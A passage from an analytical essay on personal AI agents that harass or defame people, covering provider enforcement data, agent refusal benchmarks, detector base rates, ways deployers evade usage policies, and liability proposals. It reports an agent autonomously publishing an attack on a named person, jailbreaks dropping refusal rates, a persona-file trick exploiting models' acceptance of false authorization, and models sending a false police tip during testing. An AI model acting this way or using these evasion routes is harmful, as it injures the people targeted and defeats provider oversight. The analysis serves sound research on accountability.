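| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, but Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so we can't tell whether harassment bans rose. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban. One person who kept opening new accounts after being banned would also be counted many times. A larger share of appeals succeeded, which suggests that bans became less accurate as they became more common, though a more lenient appeals team would produce the same figures.

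OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for the first half of 2026 on child safety reports (126,597) and government requests for user data (794 in all), but no total for harassment. OpenAI does sort its enforcement by category for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can count as several actions and that warnings are included under suspensions. The report covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video tool Sora. It doesn't list the API, so an agent that connects to OpenAI with an access key probably wouldn't appear in those numbers. Anthropic's EU report is similarly limited to parts of Claude.ai.

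The companies also publish case studies. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Most were involved in scams, hacking or covert political campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the case closest to personal harassment, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit reports on operations against dissidents. In one operation, operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a man who was alive. In another, they had provoked a critic into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies.

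OpenAI banned that account. But hundreds of paid staff apparently worked on those operations, so the operations are a poor guide to what unattended hobby projects do. No company appears to have published how many personal agents it has cut off for harassing people.

### Do models decline when they act as agents?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often current models, acting as agents, refuse to write an attack on a named person. The nearest evidence comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests agents with simulated tools on harmful tasks, including harassment, fraud and cybercrime. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested leading models of early 2026 on it. Depending on the model, they refused between 35.2% and 94.3% of the harmful tasks, and most refused almost none of the harmless ones. A jailbreak lowered DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate from 47.7%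 to zero, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 61.9% to 44.9%.

That spread matters when a deployer switches between models, as MJ Rathbun's did, because the agent's restraint then depends on which model handles each request.

Newer models probably do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model handles harmful requests in agent settings more safely than its predecessor, citing violent attack planning and fraud as examples. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and it also tested whether the model would run an influence campaign. A review of that model's safety report, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, identifies "accepting unverifiable claims of authorization" as a relative weakness. A deployer could exploit this by writing in the persona file that the target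 had agreed to a public roasting. None of these results is about an agent writing a single cruel blog post.

Refusal rates also depend on how openly the tester asks for harm. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) points out that tests of agents typically give one plainly malicious instruction, so they miss harm that develops over several turns. MJ Rathbun's deployer says the agent never got such an instruction. If so, these tests wouldn't cover its case.

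Results from ordinary chat don't transfer well to agents either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from refusals that cite only a lack of tools. A model that answers "I can't post to websites" hasn't objected to the post, and its reason no longer applies once OpenClaw gives it a browser. Compliance also varies widely by subject. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), chat models withheld what the user wanted in about 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, so a model that refuses to help with bombs may still help with insults.

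### Why most alarms would be false

Abusive agents are probably rare, which makes them hard to detect even with a good classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider serves 100,000 personal agents and 100 of them turn abusive in a given month. Its classifier flags 90% of the abusive agents and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The detector flags 90 abusive agents, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless agents, or 1%. About 8% of its flags are therefore correct: 90 / (90 + 999). A provider that banned every flagged account would cut off about eleven harmless deployers for each abusive one.

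Human review makes enforcement much more accurate. If reviewers confirm 90% of the abusive cases they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones, they would act against 81 abusive agents and about 50 harmless ones, so 62% of their decisions to act would be right. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 1,089 flags would take about 180 hours.

Reports from targets direct the provider to a small group of agents in which abuse is much more common. Suppose people complain about 30 of the abusive agents and 60 of the harmless ones (some complainants just dislike criticism). A third of the reported agents are then abusive. If the provider runs the detector on only those 90 agents, it flags 27 abusive ones and, on average, fewer than one harmless one.

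| Method | Abusive agents found, of 100 | Harmless agents caught | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Detector, then human review | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Complaints alone | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Detector run on complaints | 27 | Under 1 | 98% |

The 98% figure is too high. It would hold only if the detector's mistakes were unrelated to who gets complaints, but a harsh but accurate post is likely to both upset its subject and set off the detector. Complaints also miss 70 of the 100 abusive agents and arrive after the harm.

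The effect of the 1% error rate depends heavily on whether it applies to agents per month or to individual runs. An agent on OpenClaw's usual 30-minute schedule runs 48 times a day. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of runs and its mistakes were independent, about 38% of harmless agents (1 − 0.99⁴⁸) would be flagged at least once on any given day. The provider would have to wait for several flags before acting, and an agent can publish several posts in that time.

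Because these alarms are so unreliable, a warning makes more sense than a ban as a first response. It tells careless deployers that their agent may be attacking somebody, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later, and it takes harmless deployers only a minute to read.

### How deployers get around a policy

In mid-October 2025 the Chinese user in OpenAI's February report asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without it. The wider operation also used Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, where no provider could see the prompts. (The campaign flopped anyway. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views.)

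OpenAI noted in October 2025 that the abusers it caught were increasingly using several companies' models, and it described a probably Russian operation that had returned after an earlier disruption. A hobbyist needs far fewer resources to do the same, since changing an agent's model can be as simple as editing a setting. Anthropic forbids banned customers from returning through another account, but someone with a new email address and a different card may well succeed.

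Some deployers also reach a model through an intermediary that resells access to many models, so the provider may see only the intermediary's account. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required such intermediaries to get its approval, a change listed in its *We're updating our Usage Policies*. OpenAI's requirement could make deployers easier to trace if it insists that approved intermediaries keep proper records.

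A deployer can also divide the work into requests that look innocent. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) ran invented personas on social media, and they used ChatGPT partly for tasks such as extracting usernames and formatting data for worksheets. A classifier should not flag such requests. An attack on a named person is harder to disguise because some model has to write the cruel sentences, and a classifier can scan them. But the classifier can't determine from the text whether the accusation is true, or whether the sentences will appear on a public blog or in a novel.

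The target, by contrast, can see the published post but usually can't tell which model wrote it. TomWikiAssist told Wikipedia's editors that it ran on Claude, but most agents won't disclose their model. A target who is already asking all the likely providers to preserve their records can send each a complaint at the same time.

### What strict enforcement costs

A provider could catch more abusive agents by making its classifiers more sensitive, but would then block more legitimate writing. A reporter's article about a corrupt councillor resembles MJ Rathbun's post, since both name a person, use details from that person's past and accuse them of bad motives. The article differs because the reporter has evidence and the public has a reason to care, but both are hard to detect from a prompt.

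The policies protect such work unevenly. Google may, at its discretion, allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its rule on impersonation, and journalism from its rules on surveillance. Its ban on shaming and humiliating individuals includes neither exemption. Read literally, that ban covers a good deal of political satire, though Anthropic presumably doesn't enforce it that way.

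Experience in other fields suggests that over-blocking is a danger. Anthropic's classifiers for biology and hacking are much stricter than anything it is known to use against harassment. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of agents, after flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Anthropic conceded that keeping those safeguards robust would mean more false positives for a while. Those false positives may be acceptable if they help prevent a biological attack, but they would be hard to justify for preventing rude blog posts.

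Enforcement also requires a company's software, and sometimes its staff, to read what customers send. For a personal agent, that includes the memory file and perhaps the deployer's email.

Another objection to usage policies is that they let a few companies decide which lawful insults people may write with the most capable software. The First Amendment restrains the American government, not OpenAI or Google, and a customer who loses an account can appeal only to the company that closed it. This worries me less than it would for a social network, because a refused customer can still write the insult by hand and post it. The concern grows as more people write everything with these tools. A classifier that secretly weakens an answer would be worse than an open refusal, because the customer wouldn't know to appeal.

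### What a complaint can get the target

Usage policies work best against deployers who don't much care what their agents do. These deployers rarely change defaults, so if the model declines to write a denunciation, the agent doesn't publish one. A warning or a suspended account may also be enough to make them check what the agent is doing. MJ Rathbun's deployer seems to have been one of them, and a message from a provider on the first day might have led them to stop the agent sooner. Usage policies are less effective against a deployer who wants to hurt a particular person, because that deployer will just use another model.

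Even a successful complaint gives the target little more than some protection against further posts. The policy doesn't entitle the target to compensation or commit the provider to revealing the customer's name. OpenAI promises to tell people who report a violation whether it took action, but only "as appropriate". If one of MJ Rathbun's providers had closed the account, the agent could have continued using the others, and the post about Shambaugh would still have been on GitHub.

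## How should responsibility be divided?

Existing law gives someone like Scott Shambaugh a doubtful claim against the deployer and weaker claims against everyone else. Scholars and lawmakers have proposed several ways to change that. The attack on Shambaugh was mostly opinion, so the astronomy forum is a clearer test of these proposals. Suppose the agent there falsely announces that a moderator takes bribes from telescope shops, and the moderator loses paid work as a reviewer. The deployer left the agent to run by itself and never saw the post.

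### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold operators responsible for how they use a machine and manufacturers responsible for its defects. Both judgements assume that somebody could have predicted and controlled what the machine would do. When a machine changes with experience, Matthias wrote, its maker "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang). According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, he thought society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

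HIIG sees this gap in the matplotlib case, where perhaps no human decided what the agent would say, and the agent can't answer for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) predicts that the problem will grow as agents multiply, and that searching for a responsible human owner may eventually be futile.

The usual reply is that choosing to run an unsupervised agent is the blameworthy act. Someone who lets a car roll down a hill isn't excused because they couldn't predict whom it would hit. Burgess gives the end user "final responsibility" for deciding to use the whole chain of software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that after so many published incidents, a deployer knows or ought to know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. A responsible company director or public official therefore couldn't approve an agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked.

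A hobbyist isn't a company director, but the reply still applies well to personal agents. The deployer only had to foresee that a language model with a forum account and no editor would eventually write something false about somebody, not that it would make an accusation about telescope shops. Kolt also argues against letting autonomy excuse the deployer, because operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their programs.

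The reply closes only part of the gap. A deployer who tested the agent and approved its posts, but was still caught out by a clever prompt injection, has done little wrong. Being careless with an agent is also less bad than lying about a moderator, so it's odd to blame a careless deployer as if they had written the accusation themselves.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake, blaming the nearest human operator for a failure, which protects the technology and the people who designed it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include pilots who had to take over suddenly from an autopilot.

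The deployer is the person closest to a personal agent, but didn't train the model to invent details about people. The deployer of the agent MJ Rathbun also didn't design a default persona file that includes an invitation for the model to rewrite it. If that deployer bore all the responsibility, the companies and programmers who made those choices would have less reason to make better ones.

But a hobbyist has much more control than the pilots Elish describes, and in that respect is more like the airline. An airline chooses the aircraft its pilots have to fly, and a hobbyist likewise chooses the model, the tools and the schedule, and can switch everything off.

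In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary people assign blame for accidental harm involving generative AI, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in such cases. At first the participants could assign part of the fault to the AI, and about 36% did so at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that offered the system, the person who prompted it and the victim.

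In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user, the victim or both, rather than to the company, when the AI was removed. This is partly because everyone else's percentage rises when one party drops out. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift towards the user or the victim in 26 of 95 responses. One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

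This moderately supports Elish's worry, though the participants didn't deliberate as a real jury would and none of the cases involved defamation. The researchers also acknowledge that it isn't obvious the company should absorb all of the AI's share. But the shift towards victims is troubling, because a jury might decide that the moderator provoked the agent by arguing with it, and many American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of fault.

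### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Another approach divides responsibility without considering blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident costs should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Kolt proposes something similar for AI agents, dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to repair it.

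Suppose an average personal agent causes $50 of expected harm a year. Suppose also that approving every post costs the deployer $20 of their time and prevents 80% of the harm, while screening the agent's output costs the model provider $5 and prevents 30%.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer approves posts | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| Provider screens output | $5 | $15 | $10 |
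| Both | $25 | $43 | $18 |

Adding screening to approval is worse than approval alone. Approval leaves only $10 of harm, and screening would cost $5 to prevent 30% of that, or $3. On these numbers, the law should make the deployer pay for the harm, because a deployer who expects to pay will spend $20 on approval to avoid $40 in damages.

This assumes that targets can find the deployer. If they find only some deployers, approval saves a deployer only that fraction of the $40, so it's worth more than $20 only if targets find more than half. The share is probably far lower for anonymous hobbyists. If targets never find them, liability doesn't affect what they do, and a self-interested deployer won't approve anything. Screening is then the only precaution that liability can produce, and making the provider liable yields a net benefit of $10, compared with nothing from making the missing deployer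 liable.

In practice, some deployers will approve posts and others won't, and the provider usually can't tell which are which. If it has to screen everyone, screening pays for itself unless more than five in six deployers already approve their agents' posts. (For a share q of careful deployers, it prevents $15 − $12q of harm per agent, which is more than $5 when q is below 83%.)

The answer also depends heavily on the cost of approval. Approving a thousand posts a year at 30 seconds each would take a deployer about eight hours, and few people would value that time at only $20. If approval costs more than $30, screening is better even when everyone can find the deployer. Deployers could reduce the cost by requiring approval only for posts about named people. The 30% figure for screening may be too generous, though, because a classifier can't determine whether the moderator really takes bribes.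 The example also leaves out the true accusations that a cautious provider would block.

### Strict liability for the deployer

Under strict liability, the moderator would have to prove that the accusation was false and damaging and that this deployer's agent made it, but not that the deployer was careless. *The Agent Economy* (2026) calls this "sponsor liability", under which whoever creates or operates an agent is fully liable for its actions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict criminal liability for users where a risk is common knowledge. *Acting with AI* (2026) favors examining how the human and the AI shared the planning, but acknowledges that strict liability serves victims better where that evidence is unavailable. The moderator has no access to the transcripts and so lacks that evidence.

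Personal agents are usually compared to animals. Mukherjee and Chang point out that when a dog causes harm, the claim is against its owner or keeper. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. The keeper of an ordinary dog is usually strictly liable only if they knew about the trait that made it dangerous. American common law draws a similar line. Most personal agents never attack anyone, so they are more like dogs than tigers. On that comparison, MJ Rathbun's deployer might escape strict liability for the first attack but not for a second.

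*The Agent Economy* objects that sponsors would control their agents tightly, which would limit what the agents could achieve. But the moderator would want tight control over an agent that writes about people in public. The best objection is that American courts would probably find the proposal unconstitutional in the kind of case where it would help most. The US Supreme Court held in *Gertz* that states can't impose defamation liability without fault, at least for statements on matters of public concern. In England, the proposal would change little because defamation is already close to strict liability.

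### A duty to supervise

Under a negligence rule, a deployer who lets an agent publish claims about real people would owe those people a duty to supervise the agent with reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin describe one version, a duty to check the output, and *Law at the Speed of AI* supports a similar rule for organisations. A court or legislature could make the duty more specific by requiring approval of any post that makes a factual claim about a named private person.

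Under a well-known American test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. On the assumed numbers, approval costs $20 and prevents $40 of harm, so a deployer who never looks is careless and the moderator would have a good case. This rule also fits the First Amendment better than strict liability does, because a private person who sues for defamation needs to prove only negligence.

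*The AI Criminal Mastermind* objects that human review would slow agents "to a crawl", and that it's often unclear which decisions are important enough to need it. It also warns that reviewers may rely too much on the machine. These are serious problems for an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions, but a post accusing a named person is fairly easy to single out. A deployer might approve the accusation without reading it, but they would then find it hard to argue that the post wasn't theirs.

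The better objection is that a duty to supervise is useless against a deployer the moderator can't find. The moderator would also have to prove what the deployer failed to do, using records on the deployer's own computer.

### Sharing liability with the provider

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Suppose the moderator's loss is $100,000, and a jury finds the hobbyist 90% at fault and the model provider 10%. If each pays only its own share and the hobbyist is missing or broke, the moderator gets only $10,000, from the provider. Under joint and several liability, the moderator can collect the full $100,000 from the provider, which can then try to recover $90,000 from the hobbyist.

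In the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues showed participants how their percentages of fault would turn into money, and few of them moved a party across the line that decided who paid. Those who did explained the change with new arguments and never mentioned the money. Still, the result is reassuring for critics who might fear that jurors would alter their findings of fault to make the richer party pay.

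Sharing liability would serve the moderator well if the provider was at all careless, but nobody has settled how much screening a reasonable provider does. Mukherjee and Chang would trace fault by examining how the system pursued its goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and then link those features to the people who chose them. This method requires logs, which a provider may already have deleted. If the hobbyist ran a downloaded model at home, there may be no provider to share liability with.

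The best objection is that a provider found 1% at fault could end up paying for everything. It might then block most writing about named people, or stop serving frameworks like OpenClaw. A 2026 Colorado law instead divides fault proportionately between developers and deployers, though only in certain discrimination suits. Shapira and colleagues mention another possibility, which is to make AI companies give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense. The provider's profit from one hobbyist's agent may be only a few dollars, so this would do very little for the moderator.

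### Hosts that must know who runs an agent

Lawmakers could also let a site keep its immunity for an agent's posts only if it knows who runs the account. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this, but in 2017 the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed more broadly that American platforms should keep section 230 immunity only if they take reasonable steps against unlawful uses of their services. England's website-operator defence already puts pressure on a site to obtain a poster's name after a complaint.

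Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a related bargain about access. A platform couldn't turn away a user's agent just for being automated if the agent had a certificate showing that it was authorised, auditable and revocable, but it could still refuse uncertified agents. The proposal is meant for agents that shop or book things inside a user's existing account, and it doesn't suggest changing immunity. But the same certificate could show that a forum knew who was behind an agent.

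This proposal directly addresses the problem of finding the deployer, and the forum wouldn't have to judge whether the bribery claim was true. Either the moderator would get a name, or the forum would lose its immunity and might have to answer for the post.

However, like requiring signed credentials, this would force a site to check everyone to find the agents. A small volunteer forum might close rather than do so. If the rule covered only accounts that admitted to being agents, deployers would have a strong reason not to admit it. They could also move their agents to servers they rent themselves.

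### Insurance and bonds

*The Agent Economy* recommends starting with sponsor liability and gradually moving to a system that requires all agents to carry liability insurance from competing insurers or lock up cryptocurrency as security for any damage they do.

Insurance can cover rare, serious harms more fully than a bond that most hobbyists could afford. An expected harm of $50 per agent might mean that one agent in a thousand does $50,000 of damage. If every deployer paid an insurer $50 plus the insurer's costs, the insurer could compensate the moderator in full. A $50 bond would give the moderator only $50, and a $50,000 bond would exclude nearly every hobbyist. Roman law capped liability in a similar way. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master was liable for a slave's business dealings only up to the value of a fund that the slave managed, unless the master had ordered the deal.

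An insurer could also encourage supervision. Approval reduces the expected harm from $50 to $10, so an insurer that could verify approval could lower the premium by up to $40, which is more than approval costs the deployer. This would work even if no target ever found the deployer, as long as the insurer knew who the deployer was.

Making people buy the insurance is difficult because the deployers most likely to hide are also the least likely to insure. Many countries compensate the victims of uninsured drivers from a common fund. A small levy on access to models could pay for a similar fund, although people who run downloaded models at home wouldn't contribute. Insurers would also struggle to set a fair price with so few well-documented cases.

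### Where lawmakers stand

In the autumn of 2026 the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Just after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the White House's new AI task force warned developers on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm.

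Relying on lawsuits works only if somebody is liable under existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays for harm by a rogue agent or how careful companies must be. Bessent's formula also covers creators but not the person who sets an agent running.

Bills in Congress also mostly focus on developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes an exception, a bill planned by Senator Josh Hawley that would make AI firms answer for designing agents recklessly, and users for deploying them recklessly. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy call it the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The division resembles a sensible compromise between deployers and providers, but the bill is about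 hacking, so it would not help the moderator. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) likewise describes civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers. LaCasse reports that Ohm would limit it to serious physical injuries and deaths connected to AI-related cyber incidents, so it would not cover the moderator either.

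A proposal from Representative Lori Trahan is more promising for targets. She released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The moderator is a third party, so could potentially use it to sue the provider. But if the moderator's claim is in substance about defamation, the First Amendment would still require proof of fault, even if the statute did not.

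The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That would settle whether software is a product, but not whether someone can bring a product claim over words. One supporter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* calls section 230's protection of social media companies a "critical mistake". None of these proposals appears to have become law.

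The EU has abandoned its main attempt to help claimants prove fault. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The 2022 proposal would have kept the requirement of fault but let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's output. The presumption would have applied to someone using an AI system for personal purposes only if they had materially interfered with its operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. A hobbyist who wrote a combative persona file and left the agent unattended might have met that test. Without the directive, a European moderator still has to rely on national law.
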